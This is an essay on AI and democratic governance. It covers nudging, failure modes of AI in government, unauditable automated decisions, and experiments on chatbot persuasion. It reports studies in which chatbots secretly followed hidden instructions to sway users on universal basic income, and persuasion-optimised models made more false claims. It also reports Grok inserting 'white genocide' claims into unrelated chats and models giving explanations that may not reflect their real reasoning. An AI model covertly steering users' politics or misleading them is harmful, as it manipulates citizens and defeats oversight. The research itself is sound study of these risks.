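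In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined what happens when planners do get their way. His central idea is "legibility". A state has to be able to see people to tax, conscript or help them, so it simplifies by giving everybody a surname, standardising weights and measures, and mapping who owns which field. Problems begin when officials mistake the simplification for reality. German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries who wanted a predictable yield of timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil fertile, none of which appeared in their tables.

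Scott argued that the worst disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages in the 1970s, required a simplified picture of society, great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. He accepted that the records behind such a picture also make welfare and public health possible. A modern AI model can take in far more local detail than a land register, which may seem to answer part of his criticism, but it still works from what somebody has recorded, and a claimant's neighbours may know things that no database holds. AI also does not address the other three conditions, and may strengthen the planners' confidence.

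### Steering that adjusts to each person

Popper and Scott wrote about planners who issue orders. A "nudge" is a gentler method that changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing the financial incentives much, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) coined the title term for nudges that software personalises and continually updates. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers are free to ignore either, but the hump is the same for everyone and slows ambulances too. If a driver ignores the app, it suggests a new route based on the car's position and the traffic.

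The software in such a system uses data about people's behaviour in three ways. It changes what each person sees in response to that person's behaviour. It passes the data to the designer, who can reuse them elsewhere. It also adjusts everybody's choices in response to trends across the whole population. One designer can therefore steer millions of people at once, each differently.

Yeung reviews two objections to nudging that apply here with more force. The first is that the designer may be pursuing private ends. The second is that many nudges exploit lapses in reasoning, which treats people as less than capable of running their own lives, even when the ends are good. In Yeung's view, asking users to click "agree" on a privacy notice does not solve either problem.

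Yeung mainly criticizes companies, particularly Google and Facebook. Unlike Facebook's users, voters can remove those in charge, but a government can also fine or imprison people, and many citizens cannot avoid dealing with it. Software may also steer officials. Yeung counts "predictive policing", in which software suggests whom to inspect first, as a form of decision guidance. A benefits caseworker who sees a red flag beside a name is free to ignore it, just as a driver is free to ignore the map, but the flag may still influence the decision. A rule that a human must make the final decision therefore protects claimants less than it seems to.

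### Why the losing side may see partisanship

Suppose a party wins an election with 52% of the vote, then sets up the government's chatbot to favour thrift and self-reliance. Pupils and benefit claimants use this chatbot. The winners may regard the change as common sense, but the other 48% have just lost an election fought partly over those values, and now see the winners using everyone's taxes to win supporters for the next one. People who lose elections usually accept the result because they expect a fair chance to win later, and a government that tries to shape citizens' values gives them a reason to doubt that they will get that chance.

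The suspicion can do damage even if the chatbot changes nobody's mind, and it can be hard to dispel even when the government is innocent. Anybody can read a textbook or a poster and object to it, but if a system gives every user a different answer, the opposition cannot easily find out what the government is telling people, and the government cannot easily prove that it is being fair. Scharpf notes in a later text that where deeply held convictions are at stake, it may take very powerful arguments to prevent civil disobedience or violent protest. The Hong Kong government evidently lacked such arguments for its moral education course, which it shelved after the protests of 2012.

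All governments shape values. Schools teach children to share and to respect the law, public holidays honour some events and leave out others, and a tax on cigarettes expresses a view about smoking. Some influence is unavoidable, since even a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, so nobody can reasonably demand a neutral state. But differences of degree still matter for trust, chiefly whether citizens can see what the government is promoting and whether a new majority could reverse it. A compulsory school curriculum can pass both tests in a democracy. A personalised system could too, if the government published the system's instructions and let outsiders test its answers.

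### How far governments can change values

Popper's warning about moulding people matters more if moulding works, and the best evidence that it can comes from the Chinese textbook reform that Fouka and Reich cite. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. Provinces had introduced the new high-school politics textbooks in different years, so some students had used the old books and others the new ones. They compared neighbouring year groups in provinces that changed textbooks between those years, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that did not. This meant that differences between provinces, or between older and younger students generally, could not explain the result.

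Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and free markets less. They also thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy. The government had intended all of this. The share who rated their trust in local government at 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among these students, though the most common answer was still 3.

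Other parts of the programme failed. The government wanted a stronger national identity that included all ethnic groups, but the students' answers moved only slightly in that direction, and chance could explain the change. They became less favourable to environmental protection, the opposite of the official aim, perhaps because protecting the environment seemed to conflict with economic growth. Their behaviour changed little. Fewer had bought stocks or bonds, but they were no more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities.

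Cantoni and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the students had merely learned what it was acceptable to say. The survey was private, and its questions were worded differently from exam questions. Answers covered the whole scale, and more cautious students did not show a larger effect. A bigger limitation is that only 18.6% of the students invited responded, and Peking University is an elite institution with a liberal reputation, so the effect on other young people could be larger or smaller.

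These findings are mixed for social cohesion. Three years of compulsory lessons, ending in a university entrance exam, raised trust in institutions but had no clear effect on belonging or on cooperation between ethnic groups. The gain in trust came from a change of textbook. Officials in those provinces had not become more honest from one school year to the next, so the extra trust was unwarranted unless the old textbooks had made students too suspicious.

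The evidence on nudges is weaker. A 2022 meta-analysis combined 447 estimates from many studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (SD), according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. On a yes-or-no choice that splits people evenly, that would shift about 21 people in every hundred. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that did nothing, so an average of published studies will be too high. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) compares two attempts to correct for this. Szászi and colleagues put the average at −0.01 SD. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 0.04 SD, or about two people in every hundred.

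Some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero. Maier and colleagues found signs that effects varied in every field except finance, as PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) reports. Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies, since the mean of a cafeteria experiment and a pension experiment describes neither. Maier's team agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation was an important issue. The doubts have since spread to climate policy, where governments had high hopes. After a similar correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found no evidence that climate measures work when they try to change behaviour without financial incentives.

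This dispute matters for Yeung's argument, which infers the power of hypernudges from how they work without measuring it. If ordinary nudges do little on average, personalised ones start from a low base, though a system that tests constantly might still do better. Suppose a reminder letter makes half the population 5 percentage points more likely to pay a tax on time and the other half 5 points less likely. A trial would find no average effect, but software that learned which half each person was in could send the letter only to the first half and raise on-time payment by 2.5 points overall. However, Maier and colleagues found variation between studies, which does not show that individuals differ in ways software could detect and use. For now, the fear that governments can steer whole populations by rearranging their choices goes well beyond the evidence, and compulsory schooling looks like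 the stronger tool.

### Seven ways the loop can fail

AI may weaken the link between citizens and government even if nobody attempts social engineering. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens vote, protest, comment and appeal. In the processing stage, institutions weigh these demands and decide. In the feedback stage, institutions explain their decisions so that citizens can understand them, contest them and adjust their next demands. The paper describes seven "failure modes" that can break the loop. Some would persist even if every model were well aligned, meaning that it behaved as its developers intended, and others are side effects of current alignment methods.

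| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Effect of better alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ways of framing a problem | Limited, because current methods help cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Agreeable, personalised assistants harden users' views in private | Some, if training makes models less sycophantic |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments and appeals arrive faster than officials can read them | Little or none |
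| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to make than to check | Small, since harmless content also takes time to check |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably check or contest automated decisions | Some, if models' explanations become reliable |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models that carry the developer's values | None, because the model is working as intended |
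| Power concentration | The state needs citizens' work and cooperation less, so it has less reason to answer to them | Little or none |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think people's language and framing can converge while their underlying beliefs drift apart. Congested bureaucracy is the clearest case of harm that occurs without anyone misbehaving. Suppose an agency checks the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed rule, so that every comment comes from a real person. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared a great deal. Once everyone has an AI ghostwriter, officials can no longer infer this from such a letter, and they may misjudge what the public wants.

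The draft describes possible failures and gives real examples of some, but does not estimate how common or serious each one is. It also considers the view that societies will adapt, as they did to printing and the internet. It responds that institutions may now have years to adapt instead of decades, and that AI may weaken those same institutions.

### Decisions that nobody can check

"Unauditable authority" is the failure mode closest to the benefits ministry. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human officials can also be opaque, since a caseworker may act on a hunch and write nothing down, but they argue that AI is different because three problems arise together.

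The first difficulty is growing evidence that the reasoning a model displays may not match the computation that led to its decision. If the ministry suspends a claimant and the claimant asks why, a general-purpose model can fluently cite a mismatch in declared income, but that may not be the actual reason. A court can cross-examine an official under oath and check the testimony against documents and other witnesses, but nobody yet has a dependable way to do the equivalent with a model.

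The volume of AI decisions makes them even harder to review. An AI system can make millions of decisions where a caseworker makes hundreds, and appeals and judicial review developed for the slower pace. AI could help review these decisions, but somebody would then have to understand and trust the reviewing system, just as with the system it reviews.

Finally, trade secrets, privacy law or the supplier's contract can keep auditors from examining a model even when they have the tools to do so. Unlike an official, a model also has no reputation or job to lose over a bad decision. Officials who rely on one are like an employer who can neither watch employees nor threaten to dismiss them. These barriers to auditing also protect companies, because a regulator who wants to prove wrongdoing has to reconstruct how the company reached its decision.

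In Schmidt's terms, this is a failure of procedure, which can discredit even good results. It is also partly a choice, because a fraud score that adds up ten published factors can be explained without a model, and a ministry that uses a large language model for the same job has chosen to make the first problem worse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend methods that let officials change one fact in a case and see whether the decision changes. An auditor could rerun the suspended claimant's file with a different address or nationality as many times as necessary, which is impossible with a caseworker. They also recommend that agencies keep a standard record of each decision, including the model version, the data it used and how uncertain it was.

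For more serious uses they propose "Institutional Safety Levels", under which safeguards automatically become stronger as AI does more. If a court moved from using AI for internal research memos to using it for bail recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human sign off on each decision and allow appeals. Given what Yeung says about guided decisions, human sign-off is probably the weakest of these safeguards and appeal the strongest.

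### Values that arrive with the software

"Normative centralisation" concerns a government that imports someone else's values, perhaps without noticing, whereas the usual fear of value-based social engineering, as in the examples so far, is that a government will impose its own values on citizens. Developers of the most advanced models write a "constitution" or specification that sets out what a model may do, which topics it will discuss and how it should weigh competing considerations. A government that buys the model gets those commitments with it. If officials then use the model to draft policy papers or answer citizens' questions, the developer's view of what counts as a reasonable position becomes part of the administration.

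Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this with older forms of dependence, such as on SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, or GPS, the American satellite navigation system. A country that loses access to either, or whose supplier cuts off computer chips or cloud services, knows that somebody is putting pressure on it. Values embedded in a model have a subtler, more gradual influence that may never look like pressure. The developer need not intend any pressure, since the problem arises when the model does exactly what its constitution requires.

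How serious this is depends on the buyer. Developers revise their constitutions under political and commercial pressure, and buyers can often adjust a model through instructions or further training. Default settings therefore matter most where an institution lacks the skill or authority to change them. Another option is to use a model whose trained parameters are public. A country with enough computing power can run and adapt one itself, and countries with a common language could share the work. But the chips still come from a few suppliers, and the big developers offer support and guarantees that the alternatives usually lack. Someone must also decide whose values the adapted model should have. If a government avoids a foreign developer's values by writing its own constitution for a national chatbot, it will again face suspicion from the people whose values lost out.

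Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that governments buy from several suppliers and make it easy to switch between them, which would at least let officials compare answers to the same question. They also point to experiments in which representative samples of the public drafted a model's constitution. The resulting models did about as well on safety measures as models with a developer-written constitution, and showed less bias. The researchers argue that different societies should be free to reach different answers through such a process.

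### Asking citizens

Public drafting of this kind reflects a more hopeful view, that AI can give citizens more say over the metrics and values that officials now choose for them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that language models could take in opinions that many people express in their own words and summarise them for policymakers. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group meets to debate an issue, are slow and expensive to organise, and AI could make them cheaper. Models can also draft statements that people on different sides can accept.

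The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who co-wrote the paper, has long argued that a group with many different perspectives can make better decisions than a few experts. If she is right, asking claimants how to score a benefits system could make the metric better as well as more legitimate. Claimants would probably have known, for instance, that many people who fail to answer a letter never received it.

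Taiwan has tried something similar at national scale. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that 447 randomly selected citizens met in 44 online rooms in 2024 to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. AI combined their proposals the same day, and a law followed with support from several parties. Such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Most of that fall presumably came from the law and the platforms' response to it, so the figure is weak evidence of what the AI contributed. Fraudulent advertising is also easier to agree on than welfare or immigration, because almost everyone opposes it.

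MacQuillan warns that officials can use the same technology to interpret thousands of public submissions that nobody reads, or to replace the public with AI-generated characters and call the result consultation. Summarising also involves choosing what to leave out, so the hidden value judgement may move from the metric to the summary. Summerfield and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and describe work on methods that mathematically guarantee that the chosen statements represent the range of opinion in a group. Because even a perfect summary can go unread, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want standing citizens' assemblies on AI regulation, and want regulators to be required to adopt an assembly's recommendations or publicly explain why not.

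## Survey experiments on AI persuasion and faked media

A government that tunes a chatbot to shape opinion, or a leader in Kunievsky's model who prepares the public a year ahead, can succeed only if AI changes people's minds and the change lasts. Researchers have tested both conditions in survey experiments, in which thousands of paid participants discuss politics with a chatbot and report their opinions before and afterwards. The researchers assign the conversations at random, so they can be fairly confident that the conversations caused any difference between the groups. But they measure the effect on people who pay attention to the chatbot, which many voters may never do.

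### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), in which almost 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for one position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random, and the participant rated the statements again. The 707 issues were balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

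The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages the same models wrote. The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Give the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |
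| Use ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Tell the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Train for persuasion: open-source models | 2.3 |
| Train for persuasion: commercial models | 0.6 |
| Replace the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.5 |

Personal information made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the model was. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the user's initial opinion and reasons, and in others they had also trained it on details such as age, gender and party. No method increased persuasion by as much as one point. Campaigns that tailor messages to individuals may therefore gain less from AI than critics of targeting fear.

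Instructions mattered more. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, or 27% more. Two techniques that psychologists had recommended did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

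To train for persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each reply would persuade the user. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the best case, this training made a model 51% more persuasive. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A fringe group with little money could use the same method, and the safeguards that large companies build into their own models would not stop it.

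Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and instructions matter more than a model's size. That conclusion depends partly on measuring the effect of size per tenfold increase in computing power, which is an arbitrary unit. Each tenfold increase added 1.6 points, but their largest models used more than 10,000 times as much computing power as their smallest, which amounts to more than 6 points. Among the most advanced models, however, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

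### Many facts, some of them false

Most of what made the models more persuasive also made them produce more checkable claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to count these claims in each conversation, after confirming that its counts largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

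The extra claims were less reliable. An automated check rated 81% of the models' 466,769 checkable claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to supply information. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would also make six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30% of about 22), compared with an average of about one (16% of 5.6).

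False claims do not seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. A campaign manager who optimised only for votes, with no wish to mislead anyone, could therefore still choose the settings that produced the most falsehoods.

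### Candidates in three elections

A voter's preference for a candidate may be harder to change than their opinion on a policy they seldom think about. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was instructed to be respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to the participant's preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

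On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of campaign advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. Chatbots also produced double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few voters probably had settled views.

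Facts again accounted for much of the chatbots' persuasiveness. Chatbots that discussed policy were more persuasive than those that discussed personality, and chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, notes that studies of social media have often found that right-wing users share more false information than left-wing users. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. Whatever the cause, a regulator that applied one standard of accuracy to all such chatbots would correct those arguing for right-leaning candidates more often, and right-wing voters could easily take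 that for bias.

### Newer models against human persuaders

Whether AI persuasion matters also depends on what it replaces. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In August 2025, some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, while others discussed the policy with one of four models. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least, and this order largely held in a second experiment with newer versions.

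The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because a typical participant read more than 600 words from the model, several times what an advertisement can fit into a minute. Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to use information slightly helped Claude and Grok but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. The 27% gain in the British experiments therefore does not generalize to every model.

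*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), tested AI against stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, participants in the UK chatted by text with a person or with a model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public and about 13 for AI. After coaching with transcripts and the AI's own suggestions, the debaters still moved opinion by only 9.7 points.

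The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is better evidence for the importance of volume than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the volume directly. It also suggests limiting the length and speed of AI replies as a simple safeguard, because such a limit is much easier to check than a ban on manipulation.

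Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If a citizen finds a government chatbot informative, that is therefore little evidence that its claims are true.

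Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving up money for strangers is actual cooperation, which Leininger and colleagues require in their definition of cohesion. AI persuasion that could divide a public can therefore also make people more generous, at least with small sums on the same day.

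### From one conversation to a country

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, while Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same period. In the longest follow-up, carried out in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

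This fading weakens Kunievsky's argument, which assumes that changes in opinion last. If six-sevenths of the shift disappeared before the next period, roughly as in the 2026 follow-up, the leader in the tariff example would move less than 1% of the public in advance instead of 3%, and save about 1% of the expected cost instead of nearly a third. But these participants typically had only one conversation on each issue, and nobody yet knows whether frequent conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

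The other limit is how many people a chatbot can reach. The conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were recruited and paid. If 5% of a country's voters had such a conversation and moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points, of which about 0.1 points would remain several months later. That could still decide a very close vote. A party that must persuade strangers to open its chatbot may not reach even 5%. However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a developer or government that controls one of these already has an audience.

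### How the same shift can narrow or widen a divide

A chatbot that changes many minds may leave a society as polarised as before, or less so. Suppose a country has two camps on a carbon tax, one averaging 70 and the other 30 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). In each case below, a chatbot moves everyone by 10 points.

| What people hear | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
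| Nothing | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone hears the case for the tax | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Each camp hears the other camp's case | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Each camp hears its own case | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Lin and colleagues' American results resemble the third row. If every likely Trump voter talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and every likely Harris voter to the pro-Trump one, the two camps would end up 5.4 points closer together. Outside an experiment, people can choose a chatbot that agrees with them, as in the simulations by Törnberg and colleagues, or use one that flatters whatever they believe. That would produce something like the fourth row, though probably with smaller shifts, because Lin and colleagues found that chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters, who had less room to move.

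These are all changes in issue polarisation. A voter may come to accept a tax the other party supports and still despise that party's voters, much as Levendusky and Malhotra's participants became more moderate on issues and more hostile to the other party. An experimenter who asks only about the tax will miss this hostility, and the main persuasion experiments measured views on policies and candidates.

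### When users think the chatbot is partisan

People may become harder to persuade once they see a chatbot as being on the other political side. Knowing that a chatbot is AI apparently doesn't make it less persuasive, since Lin and colleagues told all their participants that they were talking to AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of apparent partisanship on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change that belief in three rounds of conversation.

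Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both donations were real, and everyone used the same chatbot.

Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of participants who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI may be biased, which named no party, had no detectable effect. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more.

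A 28% loss means a campaign needs about 1.4 times as many conversations to shift opinion by the same amount, so accusations of bias offer some protection against manipulation. But in this experiment, the accusations made people less receptive to information that most economists would consider correct. They also led each party's supporters to see the same chatbot as biased against them. The stronger warning slightly reduced trust in chatbots generally, and reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 SD. If leaders on both sides keep making these accusations, the country could lose a source that both camps had been willing to consult, whether or not the accusations were fair. The experiment covered one short conversation with one model, so it cannot show how long the suspicion lasts.

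### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Politicians with something to hide can exploit distrust by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit they gain. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". This tactic can make people unsure what is true, or give loyal supporters a reason to rally against the opponents who supposedly invented the story.

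*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested both versions in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake (a realistic fabrication made with AI). Depending on the experiment, the others read an apology or a plain denial, or saw no response.

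Both versions of the tactic worked against written reports, and they worked on supporters of different parties. Falsely calling a report fake won the politician more support than staying silent or apologizing, and at least as much as a plain denial. The tactic largely failed against video, except in one experiment where blaming opponents helped even though participants had seen the footage. A fact-check could cancel the politician's gain.

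Contrary to what Schiff and colleagues expected, the tactic did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and it generally did not lower their trust in the media. Some participants may have wanted an excuse to keep supporting the politician and accepted one they did not quite believe. That would be bad for accountability, but it would not mean that the public no longer believes anything. One invented statement in a survey may also be too little to change a general attitude toward the media formed over years of watching the news.

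People may not keep rejecting politicians' false claims that a real video is fake. All five experiments took place before the end of 2023, and video generators have improved a lot since then. Once people have seen many convincing fakes, a politician who disowns genuine footage will sound more plausible. In Gabon, the claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off an attempted coup.

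Warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt real videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help people tell real videos from fake ones, but it made them more likely to believe that real videos were fake. Such indiscriminate doubt is harmful when most news is genuine. Suppose 5% of clips are fake, and a warning leads viewers to reject an extra 10% of both real and fake clips. Out of every 200 clips, they would reject one more fake clip and 19 more real ones.

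## Field experiments with chatbots and social media feeds

Outside survey experiments, most people use chatbots for tasks like planning a trip or drafting an email, so anyone who wants to steer them politically has to wait for them to raise politics or make the chatbot do it. In May 2025, Grok began conspicuously inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In a field experiment, researchers change a chatbot or social media feed that people keep using for their own purposes, then measure their opinions days or months later.

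### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach than Grok's. They built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom about 4,400 enrolled. For four weeks, everyone used the ordinary version and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

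The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026. One group of 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, much like those in the survey experiments.

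Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two for or against UBI when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and only where the remark would fit. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it follows naturally from everyday talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, since it is a common proposal for dealing with jobs lost to AI.

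Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. On a bell curve, the covert chatbot would move a person from the median to about the 51st percentile, and the overt conversation to the 64th. When the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot measure, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building over time.

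### Why so little got through

After five weeks, UBI had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers had expected it to come up for nearly everyone, so they changed the service for all three groups. They added an economic news story to the daily digest on each user's home screen, and a week later they added suggested conversation topics about the economy or personal finance. By the end, UBI had come up at least once for 60% of the covert group. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

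Even then, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. A chatbot with a hidden agenda on a more divisive subject would have had even fewer chances to advance it, because immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

The rarity of the message explains only part of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction worked only through those conversations, it moved the people who had them by 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Rarity therefore roughly halved the average effect, but people who received the message still moved only a fifth as far as people in the overt conversation.

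The message was also very short in covert conversations, where the sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in overt ones. The survey experiments suggest that chatbots persuade largely by supplying many facts. A slanted chatbot can evidently persuade people who are already talking about the subject. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to take a favourable view with some of them. That moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

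Timing may explain some of the rest, since the researchers surveyed the overt group straight after its conversation. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to mention UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of the covert message was 0.14 SD, twice the average. But people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may differ from other users in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds.

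Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. That seems right for a single conversation, but the comparison looks less one-sided over several months. If the overt effect faded as fast as in Hackenburg and colleagues' longest follow-up, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.05 SD. A company that runs a chatbot can keep repeating its message, while a campaign may get only one conversation with each voter. Repetition did not obviously help in this experiment, though. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

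A covert instruction that reached every voter would, on the central estimate, move the electorate by about 1 point. A campaign could produce the same shift by drawing 5% of voters into an overt conversation that moved them by 21 points. However, no chatbot reaches every voter, and the users in this experiment earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

### What users noticed

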